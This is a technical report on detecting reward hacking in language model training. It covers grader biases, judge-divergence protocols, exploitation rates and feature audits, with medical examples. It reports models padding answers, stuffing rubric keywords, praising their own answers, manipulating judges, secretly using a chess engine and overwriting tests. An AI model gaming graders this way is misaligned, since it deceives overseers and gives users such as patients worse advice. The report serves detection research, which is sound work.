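# How to diagnose reward hacking from surface patterns: length inflation, structural mimicry and keyword stuffing

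## Why graders reward surface features

Reward hacking in language model training means raising an automatic grader's scores without improving the answers. It arises from the way developers train these models. After a model learns to continue text, developers give it prompts, score its answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody can score millions of answers by hand, so a program does most of the scoring. Where the program and a careful reader would disagree, training favors the answers the program scores higher.

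Many of those disagreements concern surface features, such as an answer's length, its use of headings and numbered steps, the presence of certain words, and its similarity to a layout that scored well before. A model can change all of these without knowing anything more about the question.

The policy is the model being trained, and the training grader is the grader whose score it is trained to increase. That score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly.

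### Four kinds of grader

Someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. A good reply warns that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding and suggests an alternative, usually paracetamol.

A reward model is a neural network trained on pairs of answers in which a person, or another AI, picked the better one. It gives each answer a single score, without reasons. The gap between two scores is used to predict which answer a rater will prefer. In the usual method, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the warning about bleeding scores 2.3 and a vaguer reply scores 1.1, the model predicts a 77% chance that a rater picks the warning.

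An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version as a baseline. The judge reads the question and the answer and returns a rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The ibuprofen reply might get an 8. Another version also gives the judge a reference answer for comparison.

A rubric splits the judgement into a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge marks each criterion met or not met. One criterion here might be "States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding". Gunjal and colleagues gave language models a reference answer for each prompt and had them write 7 to 20 criteria.

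A fixed rule involves no judgement. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the chosen letter with the key; for code, it runs the tests. But a rule covers only what its author thought to check. The LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reproduces a haiku from a dataset of such cases. According to the prompt, grading would depend on the syllables and the number of nature words, and the haiku's first line is the word "tree" five times.

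### From criteria to a score

The standard rubric reward is simple arithmetic: add up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divide by the total weight.

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a weight, and each c is 1 if the judge marks that criterion met and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Here is the ibuprofen question with one criterion of each sort and three possible replies:

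| Criterion | Weight | One-line warning | Tidy reply, no warning | Tidy reply, vague mention of bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrongly) |
| Names a safer painkiller | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sets the advice out in clear steps | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5 | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.0 |

The one-line warning and the tidy reply get the same score, though only the warning contains the fact the patient needs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, where meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one.

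The vague reply does even better. Suppose it contains the sentence "Bleeding is always worth discussing with your doctor." A careless judge sees the right topic and marks the warning as given. This is false credit, meaning credit for something the answer doesn't do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that a weak judge and a strong one both gave false credit. The weak judge gave far more, but in much the same forms.

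Scoring schemes differ in how they handle penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives bad behaviour a negative weight, which lowers the sum, with a floor at zero. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase each pitfall positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and add its weight when the answer complies. Read literally, their scheme means a blank answer earns the weight of every pitfall it avoids.

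### What training does with a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a batch of answers to each prompt (16 in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues), and the grader scores them. The update uses only these scores, making answers above the batch average more likely and those below it less likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts every available bit of reward from its environment.

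In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers, a grader scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model, but it creates the same kind of bias as training does. If two answers are equally good and one has a feature that the grader overrates, the grader scores that one higher.

Training usually includes a brake, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, whose strength researchers write as β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

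π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

At the optimum, the probability of answer y to prompt x is its probability under the starting model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward R. If two answers are equally good but one has a surface feature that earns a bonus b, the odds in favour of that answer are e^(b/β) times their starting value. Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02 in one experiment, where a bonus of only 0.1 would multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148. Real runs may stop well short of this optimum, but training moves the model towards it.

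### Quality, bias and noise

It helps to take the score apart. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum:

J = r_true + B + ε

J is the grader's score, r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is the bias the grader adds for features such as length or flattery, and ε is noise. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) had already used a similar split for reward models, with a bias term that depends on one measurable property, such as length.

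Noise in a grader's scores mostly averages out over thousands of answers, but bias remains because it favors features the policy can learn to produce every time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. If that is right, a judge's consistency across re-runs is very little evidence of its accuracy.

In these terms, reward hacking is growth of the bias term while quality stalls or falls. Wang, Hao and colleagues write the condition as

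d/dt E[B] > 0 while d/dt E[r_true] ≤ 0

where t is training time and E is the average over the policy's answers. Some invented numbers show why this is hard to spot. Suppose the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Underneath, quality has slipped from 0.55 to 0.50 and bias has gone from 0.05 to 0.25. The training curve looks healthy. Had quality risen to 0.60 and bias to 0.15, the curve would look exactly the same, and by this definition there would be no reward hacking, only a score that overstates the progress.

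Nobody can observe r_true, so researchers usually substitute a reference judge, a stronger or independent grader that isn't used in training. But this judge has its own biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues worked around this by deliberately adding a bias. They used an ordinary judge's score as the reference for quality, then added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise.

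Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric-based score can go wrong. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the judge may mark every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. A better judge doesn't fix the second problem. Rubrics tend to list things an answer should contain, so extra material can gain points and seldom loses any. In the runs that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, the gains were concentrated in completeness and similar criteria, while factual correctness and conciseness declined.

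Researchers disagree about what "reward hacking" means. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. But researchers also use the term when a trained model cheats on a task in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests its code must pass. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes calling that behaviour "task gaming" and reserving "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a flawed reward in training.

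Even cheating can be hard to define. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, re-ran a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess as a measure of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang changed the phrase to "your own reasoning", it used the engine in 1 game of 10. This report uses "reward hacking" to mean raising the proxy reward, in training or best-of-n selection, without improving, or while worsening, what developers meant it to measure.

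### A biased grader, an exploiting policy and a helpful style

A grader can be biased before any training starts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a plain reward model's scores correlated with answer length at r = 0.488. The paper treats this correlation as spurious, but the correlation alone can't show that, since longer answers are sometimes better. Testing it requires a controlled edit, which changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest.

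A grader can have a bias that the policy never exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested eight combinations of bonus and dataset, and no reward hacking appeared in two of them: a bonus for blessing phrases in instruction-following tasks and a bonus for a rigid format in health questions. They suspect that the behaviours were too rare in those domains for the policy to discover them in the available training time. A known bias in the grader is therefore a reason to check a run for reward hacking, but it doesn't show that hacking occurred.

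Style can also help the reader. Lambert argues against dismissing this kind of training as "just style" and cites Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer in training. It climbed 10 places on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, and Lambert thinks the extra length helped the voters. It may have, but Lambert also notes that Arena's users tend to like long answers, so the climb is weaker evidence that the length was useful.

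Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed, and structurally relevant otherwise. For example, numbered steps probably add nothing to a yes-or-no answer but a good deal to a recipe. It may be impossible to tell the two cases apart from preference data, however much is collected, because many different reward functions fit the same set of human choices.

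### Why the surface goes first

Surface features correlate with quality in the data that graders learn from. Wang, Tian and colleagues note in their survey that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The grader then has to compress truthfulness, relevance, tone and much else into one number. Length and layout survive this compression well because they are easy to detect, and they call these "survivor features". The correlation held among answers that nobody had optimised against the grader, but it breaks down as training moves the policy towards answers unlike those. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

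Surface features are also easy for a model to produce. Wang, Hao and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 300 times to produce each of their chosen features. It produced the specific words every time, the blessing phrases 98.67% of the time, self-praise 95% and the rigid format 66%. The same model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The success rates and the HealthBench score aren't strictly comparable, but a sentence of self-praise is plainly easier to write than sound medical advice. The rigid format was the hardest feature to produce, and its use also grew most slowly after the policy had found it.

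That fits the idea that cost matters, though it is a single case. The survey's wider account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, is still unconfirmed, and so far it mostly explains failures that people already knew about.

Rubrics can also reward surface features. Lambert prints one with ten criteria for a prompt about a museum exhibit. About half of them, such as clear organisation, engaging language and consistent format, would apply to almost any request, so a polished template can earn those points without addressing the question.

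Four patterns turn up most often, and each relies on a different weakness in the grader:

| Pattern | Grader weakness | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length inflation: added text without correct, relevant content | The grader links length with thoroughness, or credits what is present and seldom charges for padding | Average length climbs with the score, and the new text repeats, hedges or wanders |
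| Structural mimicry: the form of a good answer without its correct content | The grader credits the look of a worked answer without checking the steps | Headings, steps and a firm conclusion appear on answers that are wrong |
| Keyword stuffing: expected words without the claims they should carry | The judge matches topic or vocabulary and misses the missing claim | The rubric's terms are all there, but no sentence makes the point the criterion requires |
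| Template response: one nearly fixed answer for many prompts | Generic criteria fit any prompt, and the grader scores each answer alone, so repetition costs nothing | Unrelated prompts get the same opening and the same order of sections |

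## Testing whether a rising score means better answers

Because the training score alone can't tell improvement from gaming, a diagnosis starts by measuring the same answers a second time.

### Two judges, one set of answers

The standard method is the two-judge protocol, which uses a fixed set of prompts that never appear in training. At regular intervals, the current model answers all of them. The training grader and a reference judge from a different model family then grade every saved answer using the same rubric. Plotting each judge's average score against the training step gives two curves. Since the prompts, answers and rubric are identical, any difference between the curves comes from the judges.

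In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and optimised policies against imperfect proxies for it. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting model, and then declined.

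The series should include the model as it was before training, because every grader makes some mistakes from the start. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with an LLM judge as the only reward, and watched for degenerate answers, such as a lone "{", that the judge accepted as correct. They tracked the share of answers that used a given trick, were wrong and still passed. They counted a trick as exploited only when that share was at least 5 percentage points above its step-0 level at two evaluations in a row. Setting a rule like this before the run also makes it harder to mistake noise for the result one hoped for.

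### Reading the curves

A large gap between the judges' scores proves very little, because a steady gap of 30 points may mean only that one judge is stricter than the other. Suppose the reference judge is always b points too strict, so that its score at step t is q(t) − b, where q is the real quality. Between steps 100 and 500 its score changes by q(500) − q(100), because b cancels out. The same is true of a training grader that is always too generous by a fixed amount. A fixed bias moves a whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so it can't make the reference curve fall while the training grader's curve climbs.

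Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear case of that divergence in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical prompts, with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, the model answered the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, and its answers were graded by both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two scores rose together until around step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to 44. At step 600 the reference score was still below its peak, while GPT-4o-mini was awarding about 98% of the available reward on the training prompts.

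The same thing happened with smaller models, and with science prompts in place of medical ones. These are the reference judge's scores, in per cent, for ordinary training without any countermeasure:

| Model size | Medical, peak | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
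| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The medical columns may overstate the decline, because each peak is the highest of about thirty noisy readings. A later average would be slightly below that peak even if the run had only levelled off. This could account for part of a three-point drop, but the 17-point drop in the largest science run is too large to explain this way.

A reference curve that goes flat while the proxy keeps rising counts as reward hacking too. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as grader, and checked it with a panel of three stronger judges. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. If both curves rise but at different speeds, that points only to an overstated score.

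Other groups have found the same divergence with other graders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give a score without reasoning first, then trained three models against them. Most of the resulting policies reached the top score, 9 out of 9, from their own training judge, but all of them had deteriorated badly by the end of training according to the reference judge. With larger judges, the reference score peaked higher and declined later, but it still declined. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a rising training reward and a falling panel score on HealthBench with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as graders, so the problem isn't limited to old, cheap judges.

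The shape of the curves rules out a fixed bias, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's errors can change as the policy changes. If the reference judge underrates a style that the policy is drifting towards, its scores could fall while quality holds steady. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers, which late in the run consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. This makes an unfairly harsh reference judge an unlikely explanation. Even a solid divergence does not identify the cause. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators that score their own pictures, states that a rising self-score with falling external quality "establishes a failure, but does not reveal its source".

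### The exploitation rate

Average scores mix real gains with false credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at the criteria that the training grader has started to mark as met since the policy's last checkpoint, and measure the share that the whole reference panel rejects.

exploitation rate(t) = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over every criterion of every evaluation prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if every panel judge rejects the criterion, and 0 otherwise. A rate of 0 means that every new credit has the support of at least one panel judge, and a rate of 1 means that the whole panel rejects every new credit.

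Here is an invented example with a single prompt, the question from earlier about ibuprofen and warfarin. Between two checkpoints the training grader starts to credit four criteria:

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel judges who agree | Incorrect credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | No |
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
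| Names a safer painkiller | 0.7 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Sets the advice out in clear steps | 0.3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |

The new credit has a total weight of 3.0, and the incorrect part weighs 1.3, so the rate is 1.3 / 3.0, or 43%. The painkiller criterion doesn't count as incorrect because one of the three judges accepted it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 67%. Mahmoud and colleagues deliberately chose the stricter rule and describe their figures as lower bounds.

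They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on medical prompts and on science prompts, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one for each. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% in both fields. Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. The rate rose about as much when they repeated the weak-grader medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so training a bigger model did not prevent the increase.

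The starting values, 39% and 63%, probably reflect the grader more than the policy, because they come from the first evaluation interval, when the policy had had little time to learn to game the grader. The later rise is better evidence of gaming, though part of it may have another cause. The rate is a share of new credit, so it rises when real gains run out, even if incorrect credit arrives no faster than before. Removing the one fully earned criterion from the example above raises the rate from 43% to 65% with no extra gaming. Such a rise would still be a good reason to stop training, since most of what the policy was then learning would be useless. Plotting the total weight of incorrect credit next to the rate would help show whether gaming itself is accelerating.

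An outside test supports the view that the weak grader's runs went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using the benchmark's rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1. With the weak grader, the model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

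A related measure, the overclaim fraction, covers all credited criteria instead of only the newly credited ones. It is the share of criteria that the training grader credits and the reference judge rejects, and both Yang and colleagues and *STAR-GRPO* (2026) use it. At step 600 of Yang and colleagues' medical run, it was 41.5%. The opposite error, where the training grader (GPT-4o-mini) rejected a criterion that the reference judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) accepted, was 2.5%. A merely careless grader would wrongly reject criteria more often than that.

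Both measures need a rubric. For a grader that gives one overall score, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a substitute, which it applies to models that handle images as well as text. The method takes the prompts where the training reward scores the trained model's answer above the earlier model's. An outside judge then determines what share of those higher-scoring answers are hacks, such as generic replies that ignore the question. A high share means the reward is favoring the wrong answers.

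### A check without an outside judge

The methods so far all require a better judge than the one used in training, but sometimes no such judge exists or it is too expensive. For these cases, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that compares the policy with itself.

During training only the grader sees the rubric. The policy sees the bare prompt. But a model that can read the rubric usually writes a much better answer: on the medical prompts, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the criteria in front of it and 0.25 without them. If training is teaching the policy what the rubric asks for, then the answers it would write with the rubric in view should become more likely without it. The calculation has three steps:

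1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and sample 10 answers to each of 300 evaluation prompts.
2. For each answer, compute the average log-probability the model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words), once with the rubric in view and once with the prompt alone.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the answers.

Δ(t) = mean of [ ℓ_prompt(o) − ℓ_rubric(o) ]

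Here o is a sampled answer, and the two ℓ terms are its average log-probabilities without and with the rubric. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical token has a probability of 0.45 with the rubric and 0.33 without it. The logarithms are about −0.80 and −1.10, so Δ is −0.30. Δ is normally negative because the answers are sampled from the model when it is given the rubric. A value closer to zero means the model has learned more of what the rubric describes.

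In all four main runs, Δ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, but any two quantities that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is stronger evidence. Under the weak grader, Δ stopped improving in the middle of training, and in every run its best value fell within 100 steps of the panel's peak. GPT-4o-mini's own score was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before it, so it gave no signal to stop training. Across three sizes of model trained with the weak grader, picking the checkpoint with the best Δ would have lost at most 0.13% of reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for picking by the training score.

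The improvement in Δ does not seem to come simply from the policy drifting into long, rubric-shaped text. Answers grew most in the runs with the weak grader, where Δ stalled. On medical prompts, they grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader, compared with 2.8 times under the strong one.

The measure needs the model's token probabilities and a written rubric, so it can't be used with an ordinary reward model. It also uses the rubric as the standard for a good answer, so if the rubric leaves out something important, Δ can improve while that thing gets worse.

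### Costs, and the trouble with single runs

Developers don't simply train against the better judge because it costs too much. Yang and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 20 times the cost of GPT-4o-mini. Using it only for checking is affordable, but grading 1,000 answers every 20 steps still adds up to about 30,000 gradings over 600 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues used fewer prompts, 300 every 25 steps, but had three judges grade the answers. Even infrequent checks are much better than a single one at the end. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the best version of the model, which came at step 240.

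Training runs are even more expensive, so most of this evidence rests on one run per setting. Mahmoud and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random seeds, and their error bars cover only the choice of evaluation prompts. Yang and colleagues ran one of their dropout settings twice, with the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. Its late reference score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. That three-point difference is as large as the decline in the medical run described above. The two aren't quite comparable, because the decline is a change within one run, but small differences between runs aren't very reliable.

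A training run without exploitation doesn't show that a grader is safe either. Lyu and colleagues trained against each of their judges from three starting models, which differed in how often they produced each trick. On hard problems, one judge was exploited in all three runs. The model that judge was built from was exploited in only one, so a developer who had tried just one of the other two starting models would have thought it safe. The judge exploited in all three runs was the more accurate of the two on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, so accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor way to predict which grader will resist exploitation during training.

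### When the reference judge shares the blind spot

The most serious objection to this approach is that the reference judge may have the same biases as the training grader, since both are language models trained on much the same text. If both give higher scores for a confident tone, the curves will rise together and the test will show an improvement even if the answers are no better.

Choosing a judge from another family helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task with a known answer: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where 100 people had labelled each item. The judges tended to be wrong on the same items. A standard formula turns that overlap into a number of independent votes:

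n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

With k = 9 judges and an average error correlation φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same quality. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60. Putting Kohli's figures for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro into the formula gives about 1.4 votes for the three. That number may not carry over to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, because it consists of newer models from the same three companies and grading medical answers is a different task. Still, a unanimous verdict from such a panel is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

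Liu and colleagues found that this objection can hold in practice. When they trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, the reference judge's score rose along with the training judge's, which should indicate real improvement if the two curves are a reliable test. But the outputs showed that one policy had learned to manipulate the judge without doing the task. In a creative writing test, GPT-4.1, which is from a different model family than the training judge, also preferred this policy's answers to those of a respectable baseline model about 90% of the time. The training judges in these runs had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, the reference score fell in the usual way. So a reference judge is least useful when the training judge has learned from it, and even an unrelated judge can be fooled.

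Mahmoud and colleagues partly answer this by showing that their panel agrees reasonably well with people. They compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights performance on passes and fails equally, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The unanimous rejections that define the exploitation rate scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

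These figures make it unlikely that the panel's judgements are arbitrary, but two problems remain. First, the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these graders. A judge can agree with experts on ordinary answers and still fail on answers that training has shaped to exploit a judge, as Liu and colleagues' results show. Second, the strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. There is no particular reason to side with the panel when the two disagree, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under the strong grader may be ordinary disagreement between similarly accurate graders. The weak grader's results are more reliable because the panel is measurably closer to the experts than the weak grader is, and the exploitation rate also climbs.

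Some references avoid the problem. When answers are checkable, a fixed rule can serve as the reference. Lyu and colleagues used a program to compare final answers with the answer key, and its results matched a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses. For answers graded by rubric, *STAR-GRPO* uses a second judge during training to decide how much to trust the reward, and reserves a different judge for evaluation.

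An outside benchmark can also show whether answers have improved, provided it tests the skill in question and doesn't reward the same tricks. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained one model with a hidden bonus for self-praise and another without it. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other 8.5, so someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would have picked the model that was worse at following instructions.

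Two judges that use the same rubric share its omissions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model when given the rubric but the untrained model without it. Because of this, and because any automatic reference can be fooled, a person should read some of the highest-scoring answers even when both curves are rising. Liu and colleagues needed no special skill to do this. They read more than 100 answers from the policy that had fooled the reference judge and found the same trick throughout.

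## Finding which feature changed, and when

Once the two judges' scores diverge, the saved answers are the best place to look for the reason. The prompts are the same at every checkpoint, so a consistent difference between early and late answers must come from training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a difference of this kind. A researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors asked colleagues to add the words to a check for verbal tics. The check showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch of GPT-5.1, a change that no drop in a benchmark or spike in a training metric had revealed. Some releases later, OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creatures. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the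 datasets in the audit.

The same method works for any feature. You can count how often it appears in early and late answers, check whether the grader gives higher scores to answers that have it than to other answers to the same prompt, read the answers that have it, and find the training step where its frequency started to rise sharply.

### A fixed list of features

It's best to write the list before looking at the outputs, because in a few thousand answers something will always have changed by chance. A reasonable starting list:

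| Feature | How to count it | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words or tokens per answer | Some prompts need more |
| Headers, bullets, bold | Markers per 100 words | Raw counts rise with length anyway |
| Repeated phrases | Share of answers containing the same five-word sequence | Prompts on one topic share vocabulary |
| Overlap with the prompt | Share of the prompt's content words that the answer repeats | Some restating is normal |
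| Overlap with the rubric | Share of the rubric's distinctive words in the answer | Good answers contain many of them too |
| Self-praise | Phrases claiming that the answer is complete or meets the requirements | Quoted or requested self-assessment |
| Disclaimers | Stock advice such as "consult a doctor" | Sometimes the right advice |

Layout is on the list because a search for suspicious words would miss it. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for features that separate preferred from rejected answers in a set of preference data. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest features weren't words, and most of the features it found across the data were measures such as length thresholds and counts of list items. Disclaimers are on the list because rubrics reward them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that safety criteria, such as advising the user to see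 a healthcare provider, carried 8.4% of the rubric weight in one medical run, and that a stock sentence at the end of an answer can satisfy them. Self-praise is on the list because Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier report of models writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

Counting a word or phrase can flag answers, but someone has to read them to tell whether the wording is a problem. When OpenAI widened its search, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Similarly, *OPD Before RL* (2026) uses phrase matching to flag answers that claim to be correct, then has a judge regrade them with instructions not to reward the claim alone.

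### Ranking the suspects

Putting all the features on one scale makes their growth comparable:

growth = (late average − early average) / standard deviation of the early answers

If answers averaged 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and now average 500, length has grown by 2 standard deviations. If bold phrases went from an average of 4 per answer to 6, with a standard deviation of 4, they have grown by 0.5 standard deviations. The formula is unreliable for a phrase that almost never appeared early on, because its standard deviation is close to zero. The change in percentage points is a better measure for such phrases.

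The second measurement is how well each feature predicts the training score among answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have 100 and 150 words and score 0.80 and 0.90, while two answers to a hard prompt have 400 and 500 words and score 0.40 and 0.50. Across all four answers, longer ones score lower, but within each prompt the longer answer scores 0.10 higher. The comparison within each prompt is the one that matters, because training rewards an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt.

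The main suspects are features that have grown a lot and also predict the score among responses to the same prompt. If a feature predicts the score but hasn't grown, the grader may have a bias that the policy hasn't exploited yet. Showing that a feature affects the score takes controlled edits, because a feature can predict the score without affecting it.

The most useful answers to measure come from the middle of a feature's rise, when only some answers have it. Once every answer has it, the feature no longer separates high scores from low ones, so it looks harmless. Tied scores cause a similar problem. At step 600 of one run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the prompt groups, so no feature could predict the score within those groups.

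A feature can also grow without being rewarded. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model being trained to play the board game Diplomacy, with a small reward for each message it sent. The model started sending duplicate messages, but it also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Similarly, OpenAI found that creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward didn't apply, as in samples with it. So an unrewarded habit may be a clue to a similar habit that is rewarded.

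Growth in formatting at the very start of a run is weak evidence of gaming. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on maths problems and tracked its internal features over 13 checkpoints. The features that grew corresponded to arithmetic operators, step breaks and the marks around formulas, and about 86% of the growth came in the first 50 steps. Strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer inside the expected wrapper, rose from 5% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Much of the early gain came from putting answers where the grader could find them, which is neither gaming nor better maths. Comparing step 0 with the final step would therefore rank formatting features as the most changed even in a healthy run. It helps to also compare the checkpoint where the reference score peaked with the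 last one.

### Narrowing down the onset

A 600-step run with a checkpoint every 20 steps has 30 checkpoints to search. It is safer to measure a few widely spaced checkpoints first, then search closely between the two where the feature's frequency rises, than to halve the range repeatedly. Halving would take about five comparisons, but it assumes that the frequency only rises, and real frequencies fluctuate.

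Wang, Hao and colleagues recommend this workflow to human auditors and ask for three pieces of evidence: a baseline where the feature is weak or absent, a stretch where it rises sharply, and later answers where it still earns reward. Knowing when the rise began also helps to rule out causes. A feature that began to rise sharply 200 steps after the reference score began to fall can't have started the fall.

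### Runs with a planted bias

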